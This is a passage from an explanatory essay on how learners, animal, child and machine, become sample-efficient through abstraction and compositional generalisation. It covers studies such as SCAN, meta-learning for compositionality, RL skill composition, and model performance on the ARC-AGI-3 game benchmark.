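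A learner picks up the general rule best by seeing a few marbles from each of many bags. In the simulations with 64 marbles, drawing two from each of 32 bags worked best. With 32 from each of two bags, the learner finds out a lot about those two but hardly anything about bags in general. With one from each of 64 bags, it learns nothing about whether bags are mixed.

### Learning the general rule first

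Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, found that a learner can generalise before it understands the particular cases. They simulated a learner that observed 50 small systems, each with four variables that could affect one another. One variable in each system was an intervention, meaning that it is set from outside the system, like a light switch that a person flips. The learner had to work out which of 543 possible sets of causal connections each system had, and which of 691 general theories of causes held across the systems. According to the correct theory, nothing inside a system affects an intervention, an intervention directly affects at most one other variable, and a visible feature marks which variables are interventions.

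In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it learned about individual systems as well as a learner that knew the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction".

Counting possibilities helps to explain this. Picking one theory out of 691 takes about as much information as 9.4 yes-or-no answers. Picking the right connections for one system takes about 9.1, but the learner has to do that for each of 50 systems. Every observation bears on the theory, but on only one system's connections. Variety also helped. With the total number of observations held fixed, learning from only five systems was very slow, while a learner with 500 systems caught up with the others after three observations of each system.

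This was an ideal learner that checked every possible theory against all the evidence, and the researchers had made sure the correct theory was among them. It also needed some help from perception, because it learned the theory extremely slowly when no visible feature marked the interventions. Features that marked only half of them were enough. The result shows that a baby's early general knowledge need not be inborn, but it doesn't show that babies learn it this way.

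### Monkeys and toddlers

The best-known animal evidence comes from Harry Harlow, who in 1949 gave monkeys 344 problems with the same structure. Each problem had two new objects, and the food was always under the same one. A monkey had to guess on its first choice, but if it understood the set-up, it would get the second right. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys were right on 52 per cent of second choices in the first eight problems, close to chance, and on over 90 per cent in the last 112. Once a monkey knows that the food stays under the same object throughout a problem, it needs only one trial to learn which object that is.

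How much the monkeys practised mattered less than what the practice required. Monkeys that had 2,000 trials on the same six pairs of objects did no better on new problems than untrained monkeys. In another study, monkeys practised with just four objects in all possible pairings, so that an object that was right in one problem was wrong in others, and they did very well on new objects immediately. Unlike the first group, they couldn't succeed by memorising which objects were right, which may be why only they learned something that carried over.

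Harlow described the change as learning to learn. Medin doubted that it required a complex process of abstraction, and argued that monkeys might simply generalise feedback from expected rewards to each new pair of objects. The monkeys clearly improved, but the improvement alone doesn't show what they had learned.

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this more directly with toddlers in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*. Most object names that small children learn in English depend on shape. Cups, for example, come in many colours and materials but share a similar shape. Yet 17-month-olds don't usually extend a new name to other objects of the same shape. The researchers taught eight children of this age four invented names, such as "zup", over seven weekly play sessions. Each name belonged to two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours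 and textures.

Afterwards, the researchers showed the children a new object with a new name and asked them to find another one. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for eight untrained children and 33 per cent expected from guessing. Parents reported that the trained children also learned an average of 41.4 new object names in everyday life over eight weeks, compared with 13.8 for the untrained children. The two groups learned other kinds of words at about the same rate. The trained children had apparently learned a rule from four categories that made every later object name easier to learn. Learning such rules could be one way that children's word learning speeds up with age, as Frank found it does.

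In case the parents of the trained children had started to practise naming at home, a second experiment had all the parents bring their children to similar weekly sessions. One group learned names for two categories based on colour and two based on texture. These children learned the categories but no general rule, and their vocabularies grew more slowly than those of a group trained on shape. Children who played with the shape categories without hearing names also failed to extend new names by shape. Kemp and colleagues' model reproduces the main effect, but it can't explain why the children needed to hear names, because it would learn the rule from any clearly grouped objects, even without names. The size of the effect on vocabulary is uncertain because each group had only eight children, but the second experiment makes it more likely that the training caused the effect.

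### Merging situations and combining actions

In reinforcement learning, abstraction can apply to both situations and time. Suppose a delivery robot in a building with 100 rooms records which room it is in and whether each of 20 lights is on, which gives about 100 million possible combinations. If the lights don't affect deliveries, the robot can treat all the combinations with the same room as a single state, leaving only 100 states to learn about. What it learns with a light on then also applies with that light off.

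This is called state abstraction. It is safe to merge two situations, s₁ and s₂, if every action a leads to the same expected reward from both and the same chance of ending up in each merged group G:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

The robot only has to predict the things that affect its deliveries, not which lights will be on. The compact list of numbers that EfficientZero V2 computes from a game screen serves a similar purpose, though the program has to learn from its own play which information to keep.

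Temporal abstraction treats a series of actions as a single step. If a delivery takes 100 moves, each in one of four directions, there are about 10^60 possible sequences, and a robot that tries them at random may never earn a reward. If the robot has already learned routines for getting from any room to each neighbouring room, and the delivery takes five routines with four to choose from each time, there are only 1,024 sequences. Researchers call such a routine an option, and define it by where it can start, how it chooses actions and when it stops. The robot has to learn the routines first, but it can reuse them for every delivery in the building.

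A commenter on the LessWrong reply to Byrnes thinks temporal abstraction is crucial to how people learn and plan from little experience. For example, someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport and doesn't plan each footstep. The commenter knows of few systems that combine a world model that uses temporal abstraction with learning how to act, but notes that language describes actions at every scale, from "lift your foot" to "move to Spain", so language models may have learned some temporal abstraction from text.

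### Building a library

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues built to write programs, turns code it keeps reusing into functions, as a programmer would. It first tries to solve a set of tasks, each given by a few examples of inputs and outputs. It then searches its solutions for recurring fragments and adds the useful ones to its library as new functions. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, then returns to the tasks it couldn't solve. In this way, it built a function that finds the nth-largest number in a list and used it to write a program that sorts lists.

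Suppose a task needs a program of 30 pieces, chosen from 20 basic functions. There are about 20^30, or 10^39, such programs, and the bound gives about 930 examples at the same ε and δ as before. If adding 20 functions to the library shortens the program to five pieces, there are only 40^5, or about 100 million, possible programs, and the bound falls to about 215 examples. That is about a quarter as many examples, but the number of programs to search falls by a factor of about 10^31. For a system like this, the library's main benefit is therefore to make the search feasible. A learner with unlimited computing power could do without the library if it had about 700 more examples.

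### Teaching a language model with patterns that mean nothing

Text contains both facts and general patterns, so it is hard to tell which helps a language model learn. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* by first training on data that contains no facts.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together at each step, according to a fixed rule about each cell's neighbours. The researchers used 12-by-12 grids in which each cell had one of ten states, and a small neural network with random weights determined each cell's next state. Every sequence came from a different random network, so a language model predicting the next part of a sequence faces a new rule each time, much as Harlow's monkeys faced new objects. The model can't rely on remembered facts and has to work out the rule from the steps it has already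 seen.

The models first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Models that skipped the patterns needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach their final performance as the pattern-trained models needed to match it, counting the synthetic tokens. The pattern-trained models also finished with about 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Models that instead started with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, about ten times as much data, ended with a higher perplexity than the pattern-trained models and took about 1.4 times as long to reach the same level.

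This doesn't mean that a token of automata is generally worth ten tokens of text. All the models in that comparison later trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text, so the extra web pages gave them more of the same kind of data, while the automata gave them something different. The effect on reasoning was also small, with the score on a test of school mathematics problems rising from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent when 32 attempts were allowed. A factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the gap between models and people. The study also tested models only up to 3 billion parameters.

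When Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers, which let a model relate each token to earlier ones, most of the benefit of training on automata disappeared. After that training, the models had 22 times as many attention components that look for earlier occurrences of the current pattern as models with random weights. These components support in-context learning. The models had apparently learned a way of finding rules that was useful for text, even though the automata's own rules were not.

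### When the abstraction is wrong

The same experiment shows how an abstraction can do harm. The other main layers of the network, which process each token separately, had adapted to the automata. Models learned web text less well when these layers kept their weights than when the weights were reset, though for code it made almost no difference. Automata with fairly regular patterns helped most with code, and those with more complex patterns helped most with web text.

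The counting argument assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. Suppose that a fifth of the parcels contain batteries, and that the right answer for these is the opposite of what the clerk's three features suggest. No rule based on those features can be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many parcels the clerk sees. The clerk improves quickly and then stops, while someone who considers all 20 boxes improves extremely slowly but eventually becomes more accurate. The delivery robot has the same problem if it ignores its battery level, because it may deliver the parcel in one situation and end up stranded in another that it treats as identical.

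An unhelpful expectation can slow learning without making the task impossible. In a study that Medin reviews, squirrel monkeys spent 3,000 trials choosing objects that were rewarded at random half the time. They were then slower than usual at learning to learn. One plausible reason is that they had come to expect their choice of object not to matter.

A learner can protect itself against a wrong abstraction by treating it as likely instead of certain. Commenters on the LessWrong reply to Byrnes similarly point out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program, can learn simple things from little data because it treats short programs as more likely. If a learner gives the true rule a probability p in advance and always adopts the most probable rule that fits the data, ln(1/p) replaces ln|H| in the bound. Suppose the clerk gives 99 per cent of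 the probability to rules based on the three features and spreads the other 1 per cent over all possible rules. If the three features are enough, this caution adds less than one example to the number needed. If they are not, it adds 46 to the 7.3 million that the clerk would have needed anyway.

Considering many other rules therefore requires very little extra data, but it does require more computation, because the learner has to search them all. Solomonoff induction would need infinite computation, so real learners have to leave most possibilities out.

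Learners can also learn where an abstraction applies. Shape is a good guide to the names of solid objects but a poor one for substances, since a heap of sand and a handful of sand are both sand. Children seem to know this before they are three. Kemp and colleagues gave an extended version of their model two examples from each of four categories, two of solid objects and two of substances. The model separated the object categories from the substance categories without being told how many groups there were, and learned to classify objects by shape and substances by material.

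Keeping more detail than seems necessary can also help. *Towards Sample-efficient Overparameterized Meta-learning* (2022) shows that, for tasks like those Du and colleagues studied, the best representation usually has more dimensions than the smallest set of features the tasks share. In the earlier example with 1,000 raw measurements, keeping 20 features instead of 10 would raise the number of examples a new task needs from about 100 to about 200, still far below the 10,000 needed from scratch.

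## Do neural networks recombine what they have learned?

An abstraction saves data because one piece of knowledge covers many situations. A learner saves even more if it can combine such pieces freely. Suppose a household robot has to follow instructions like "wipe the tray by the sink", each combining one of 10 actions, one of 10 objects and one of 10 places. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tasks, but only 30 parts. If the robot needs 50 examples to learn each task separately, it needs 50,000 in total. If it needs 50 to learn each part and can then combine the parts, it needs 1,500. Learning an eleventh object would then let it do another 100 tasks.

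The choice of examples matters. Ten tasks are enough to show every part once, but if the robot only ever wipes the tray, and always by the sink, it can't tell what "wipe" means apart from "tray". Suppose it learns one task, then every task that differs from it in just one part. After 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28 tasks, it has seen what every part contributes and should be able to do the other 972. This assumes that each part works the same way in every combination, which is only roughly true in a kitchen (wiping a glass is not much like wiping a hot stove).

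Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that were learned separately. People do this all the time, but researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can.

### The 1988 challenge

The best-known argument against neural networks came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that mental abilities "always exhibit certain symmetries". For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, and explained it by proposing that people think in a "language of thought", which has rules for arranging symbols that keep their meaning, much as sentences are built from words. The same symbols and rules produce both thoughts, so anyone who can think one can think the other. Neural networks, then called connectionist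 systems, consist of simple units and weighted connections, and nothing in that design provides symbols or rules.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted, as their opponents did, that a network could implement a system of symbols, and they did not say that networks were incapable of such thoughts. *Systematicity redux* sets out their challenge as a dilemma. If a network theory can't explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of network units, it only describes the hardware for the older theory and is not an alternative to it.

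That second possibility matters a great deal to philosophers of mind but much less to research on sample efficiency. A network that recombined its knowledge would need less data whether or not it contained a language of thought. The practical question is whether training produces this ability and how many examples that takes.

### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test made up of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the sequences use six actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once, then walk three times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, at the time the leading design for machine translation, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

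The networks did very well when the training commands were chosen at random. After training on 80 per cent of the set, the best one got 99.8 per cent of new commands right. One of the strongest designs still scored about 93 per cent after training on roughly 840 commands, or 4 per cent of the set, but only 5 per cent after training on 210.

The results were very different when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one test, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. A person who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean will understand "jump twice" immediately. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. The score was 90.3 per cent in the same test with "turn left", probably because the networks had already been trained on the left-turn action as part of other commands,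 such as "walk left".

The networks' internal activity suggests why they failed. One network had learned how "twice" changes the other verbs, but it did not represent "jump" as another verb of the same kind. On a scale where 1 means identical, its representation of "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15.

Lake and Baroni conceded that this test might be too hard, since the networks had no evidence that jumping resembles walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 added, the best network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining ones right. With 16 it got 77.8 per cent, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. Although the added examples were few, the training program repeated "jump" commands about 10,000 times in all.

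The networks also did poorly on commands that needed longer sequences of actions. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network was right on 20.8 per cent of commands that needed 24 to 48.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. That warning proved useful, because a later network solved the "jump" test almost perfectly but failed completely on the length test.

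### Practising on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023) introduced that later network in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer with only 1.4 million parameters but changed the problems it was trained on. Each problem had its own small, randomly generated language, so the same words meant different things from one problem to the next. The network received some instructions with the correct outputs, then had to carry out new instructions in the same language.

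Remembering what "dax" meant in an earlier problem does not help here, so the network can succeed only by working out the words' meanings from the examples and combining them. Lake and Baroni called the method meta-learning for compositionality and trained the network on 100,000 such problems.

They then gave the network and 25 people the same test in a new language. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. The word "fep" meant "repeat three times", so "dax fep" was red, red, red. The word "kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. After 14 examples, people got 80.7 per cent of the new instructions exactly right and the network got 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8.

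The network's mistakes also resembled people's. Both sometimes gave exactly one circle for each word, as if "fep" were just another colour. This resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them.

The practice problems for SCAN were made by swapping the meanings of words in the training commands. The table compares the results with those of earlier networks and a transformer trained without these problems.

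| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, practised on changing meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" seen only by itself | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | – | 0% |

The network had practised exactly the kind of recombination that the test required, so its success shows that a transformer can learn to recombine, but not that it would learn this from ordinary experience. Lake and Baroni accept much of this. They write that the method doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network hasn't practised, and its score of zero on longer sequences is a clear example. They also say that no child learns from a stream of artificial grammars, but point out that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine functions either, and may improve it through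 practice.

The objection is right about where the skill came from, but it matters less for how many examples it takes to learn something new. The network saw up to 2.4 million example instructions during training, not counting repeats, and then needed 14 for a new language. People also came to the test with a lifetime of using language. As with the shared features in the previous section, a learner acquires the skill once and can use it for many later tasks.

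### Does scale produce the ability?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that, under certain conditions, networks can learn to recombine simply by becoming larger and seeing more data. This would be much more convenient than inventing a stream of practice languages for every subject.

Researchers built families of artificial tasks from a fixed set of parts. In one family, each task mixed up to 3 of 16 parts in varying strengths, and there are 560 ways to choose 3 parts from 16. They trained simple networks with no built-in representation of parts on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the predictions for new combinations accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct answers. Describing a task by a list of its parts, by an instruction in words or by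 examples made little difference. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks, so larger families required training on a smaller share of their tasks.

The conditions concern which combinations appear in the training data. A network can't learn a part that never appears, and it did noticeably worse when some parts were rare. The parts must also mix. If one group of parts never appears with the others, as with the robot that only wipes trays by the sink, several rules fit the training data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which is correct.

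Recombination has been harder with images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour, and left some pairs out of the training set. When each property had three possible values, the networks were nearly perfect on pairs they had seen, but their accuracy at recognising digits dropped by about 78 per cent on new pairs. Training on four times as many pictures of the same pairs barely helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent.

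Training on more pairs did help. Networks that had seen less than about a tenth of the possible pairs stayed at chance on unseen pairs. Those that had seen between a quarter and three-quarters reached 60 to 80 per cent accuracy, and only those that had seen more than three-quarters went above 90 per cent on most of the datasets. A learner that has to see three-quarters of the pairs saves hardly any data by recombining what it has learned.

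Networks should be able to generalise from far fewer pairs. Uselis and colleagues proved that two pairs for each value are enough if the network represents a picture as the sum of a colour component and a shape component. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairs. The trained networks developed this additive structure, but only after seeing most of the pairs, when few new ones remained. Two large pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, partly had this structure. Given two pairs for each value, they classified some properties of new pairs with over 90 per cent accuracy and others much less accurately.

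In SCAN, only 4 per cent of the commands were enough, but most of the new commands in that test joined two familiar halves with "and" or "after". Even when the networks trained on only 2 per cent of the commands, every test command without such a join had also appeared in training, on average eight times. The number of possible combinations matters too. In a simulated-robot experiment in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), the robot always trained on a third of the possible instructions, but its success on the others fell from 85.1 to 29 per cent when the vocabulary shrank from 17 words to 11. So small grids of two properties are probably close to the worst case for recombination.

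### Can researchers find the parts inside a network?

If a network works with reusable parts, those parts should be detectable in its internal activity. Redhardt and colleagues tested this by training a simple linear decoder to identify from that activity which parts a task contained. In networks that could handle new combinations, the decoder accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the variation. In networks that failed, the information faded in the deeper layers, even when the researchers had given the list of parts directly as input. In four image generators, the concepts in a prompt were also easier to decode for the kinds of scene that the generators composed correctly.

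This is a correlation, and a decoder can pick up information that the network never uses, a problem that also arose with the networks trained on newborn chicks' views. A stronger test would be to change one part in the internal activity and check that only the corresponding part of the output changes. Still, together with the isolated "jump" in SCAN and the additive structure in the vision networks, these results suggest that successful networks learn something like parts when the training data makes them useful.

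### Teaching language models to combine skills

Making pretrained language models larger has helped less reliably. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which, after further training, larger models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did improve when they learned in context, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

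More recent experiments have tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They taught all 25 to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then trained it on problems that used only some of them. Finally, they tested the model on combinations of the other functions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

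| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | about 5% | about 1% |
| Imitating correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | about 30% | 15% |

More practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90 per cent but did little to help it combine them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions made it much better at combining them, even three or four at a time. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown, but had practised combining only on strings, solved 35 per cent of the three-step problems.

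*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models learned to solve short arithmetic problems, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. A model that had seen chains of two learned to solve longer ones, but a model that had seen only separate problems did not improve. The starting difficulty may explain the conflict. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that sometimes succeeds. The string model probably solved some of its two-function problems through luck or partial skill, and so received some rewards, while a model that starts with chains of three may never receive any.

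Other studies also found that models need some practice with combinations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, while training on sequences generally improved both. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used another version of the Countdown game and found that reinforcement learning led to solutions with structures that had not appeared in training, although some lopsided structures stayed difficult.

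Models can learn to combine operations from fairly few examples. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters solved none of the two-step test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After training on 100 two-step examples it solved 18.3 per cent, and after 250 it solved 33.6 per cent. Model size made less difference. With 250 examples, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 29.6 per cent and one with 32 billion solved 36.6 per cent. Success also varied a great deal between operations. One of the trained models solved about two-thirds of the problems that ended with certain operations but none that ended with cropping, so it had not learned a rule that worked for all of them.

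### Missing parts, missing rules and accumulating errors

A model can get a problem with many steps wrong for several reasons, which call for different remedies. It may not have learned one of the parts, such as one of the string functions, and then it needs examples of that part. It may have learned all the parts but not how to combine them, and then it needs examples of combinations. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a model working from examples in its prompt has to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. Or the model may have learned everything it needs but still make occasional errors, which add up over many steps.

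Slips follow simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error spoils the result, it completes n steps with probability

p^n

A model that is 99 per cent accurate on each step completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Training on more examples of the task may not be the best way to make this improvement, because a model that checked its work and corrected nine out of ten errors would reach 99.9 per cent without them.

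The formula also helps to show whether slips are the main problem. Yuan and colleagues' best model solved 64 per cent of two-function problems, which corresponds to 80 per cent per function. If it slipped at the same rate on longer problems, it would solve 51 per cent of those with three functions and 41 per cent of those with four, but it solved only about 30 and 15 per cent. Results on SCAN were similar. When Lake and Baroni told their best network how long each answer should be, it got 96 per cent of the 24-action commands right. At a constant rate of slips, it would have got about 92 per cent right at 48 actions, but it got 23 per cent.

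So later steps must be harder than earlier ones, or longer problems must be harder in some other way. He and colleagues suggest that this is because each operation in a sequence works on the output of the previous ones, and practice on single operations may never have covered such inputs. A model can therefore seem to have learned an operation when it can only apply it to typical inputs. Yuan and colleagues' error analysis fits this explanation. After reinforcement learning on pairs, their model rarely ignored the structure of a problem, and 55 per cent of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

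According to He and colleagues, a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues represented the steps of fixed algorithms as graphs and showed that transformers can do worse as problems combine more steps. This was true of the models of the time, and it is still true of the smaller models in the recent experiments. The decline is not a fixed limit of the architecture, though sceptics often cite the study as evidence that transformers can't reason through many steps. The strongest current models write and debug long programs, which takes many steps that depend on one another. They can write down intermediate results, run their code and correct what fails, which keeps errors from accumulating. Their success is weaker evidence of how well they recombine knowledge from few examples, because their developers don't publish how many combined tasks the models practised on.

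## How much data does a current model need to learn a new task?

For a small task with fixed rules, a current model can need less data than a person. In tests published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games by playing them, and finished most levels in fewer moves than the typical person who finished those levels. Its weights did not change, so it learned entirely in context. Skills that developers train into the weights seem to take far more data, and Patel thinks each one requires the work of hundreds of human experts.

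### Games without instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test built on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It has 135 games, of which 25 are public. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. They get no instructions, so they have to find out what each key does and how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

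The designers also limited how much prior knowledge could help. Expectations about solid objects, gravity and goals are useful, but the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. Familiar pictures, such as keys, helped people in the platform game that Dubey and colleagues studied.

Members of the public tried the games at a centre in San Francisco. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

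If the human baseline for a level is h moves and a model takes a moves, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 100 per cent. A model that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1 per cent. In practice the slower model would score nothing, because the testers save money by stopping a model at five times the human count. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

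A very low score therefore usually means that the model didn't finish, so the ratio of model data to human data can't be calculated. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four frontier models tested, at 0.5 per cent. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total. A model could get 0.5 per cent by finishing the first level at human speed in one game out of ten and failing everything else.

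| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

In the standard setup, a model can carry its written notes from one move to the next, but not its private reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a second setup, which keeps the reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long game. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in this setup. The two November scores in the standard setup come from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

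When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Frontier models tend either to fail to work out the rules at all or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could finish the games.

### Astra's shorthand and earlier models' mistakes

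Astra's notes give some idea of how it needs so few moves. It invents a compact notation for each game. In a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. In another game, one short line recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Most of the screen's 4,096 cells don't matter for the next move. Leaving them out is the same kind of state abstraction that helped the delivery robot, but Astra had to discover during play which details it could ignore.

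Astra did something similar with code when it could run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against the screen.

Earlier models formed much worse theories of how the games worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Both models often mistook the games for ones in their training data, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

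The most common failure was noticing what a key did without working out what it was for. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 found by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two. Models could also finish a level without learning its rules. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported the character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

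It isn't clear why Astra does so much better. One possible reason is training on large numbers of generated games. The foundation suspects that developers' models had similar training for its two earlier tests, because a Gemini model used those tests' colour numbering although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. Any such training would count towards Astra's lifetime data, and its new-task data for an unfamiliar game would still be small.

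### How far can the scores be trusted?

The scores depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the standard setup. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 screens at most. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

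ARC Prize replied that a single standard setup keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, though it has since decided to publish both kinds of score. The setup that preserves reasoning seems better for measuring how much data a learner needs, since a person who forgot all his thoughts after each key press would also play badly. But comparing scores from different setups can't show progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, when Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7.

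Keeping a good record of the game seems to matter more than reasoning at length before each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second setup, well above its best result in the standard setup.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a setup that helps even more. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this setup, Sol reached 95.35 per cent on the public games without any change to its weights. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and counted the better score, so the figure overstates what Sol learns on its first attempt at a game. It still suggests that much of the ability was already in the weights.

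People who know some of the games can also build that knowledge into a model's setup. In early tests, one specialised setup raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

The human baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) reached the end. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on these games. A perfect score is therefore much better than an ordinary person's result, although ARC Prize correctly says that people can solve every game.

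However, people had little reason to save moves. They earned the same $5 however many keys they pressed, and trying a key is often the quickest way to find out what it does. Some could probably have finished in fewer moves if that had been the goal, so Astra's lead of about two to one may partly reflect how people chose to play.

Astra is also expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted. At the public games' completion rate, people cost about $35 per completed game, including the bonus, roughly a tenth as much as Astra. Astra's expense is for computation, not data, and it is falling. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 per cent on a competition's public leaderboard from a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card.

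### Learning in less tidy worlds

The most serious limitation is that every game is a small, closed world in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A learner can therefore learn a rule from one observation, as the game-playing agent EMPA could. Where results are noisy, a learner has to repeat its experiments and may still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for symbolic models for years, welcomes Astra's symbolic models of the games but says the key question is how robust Astra's ability to build them is.

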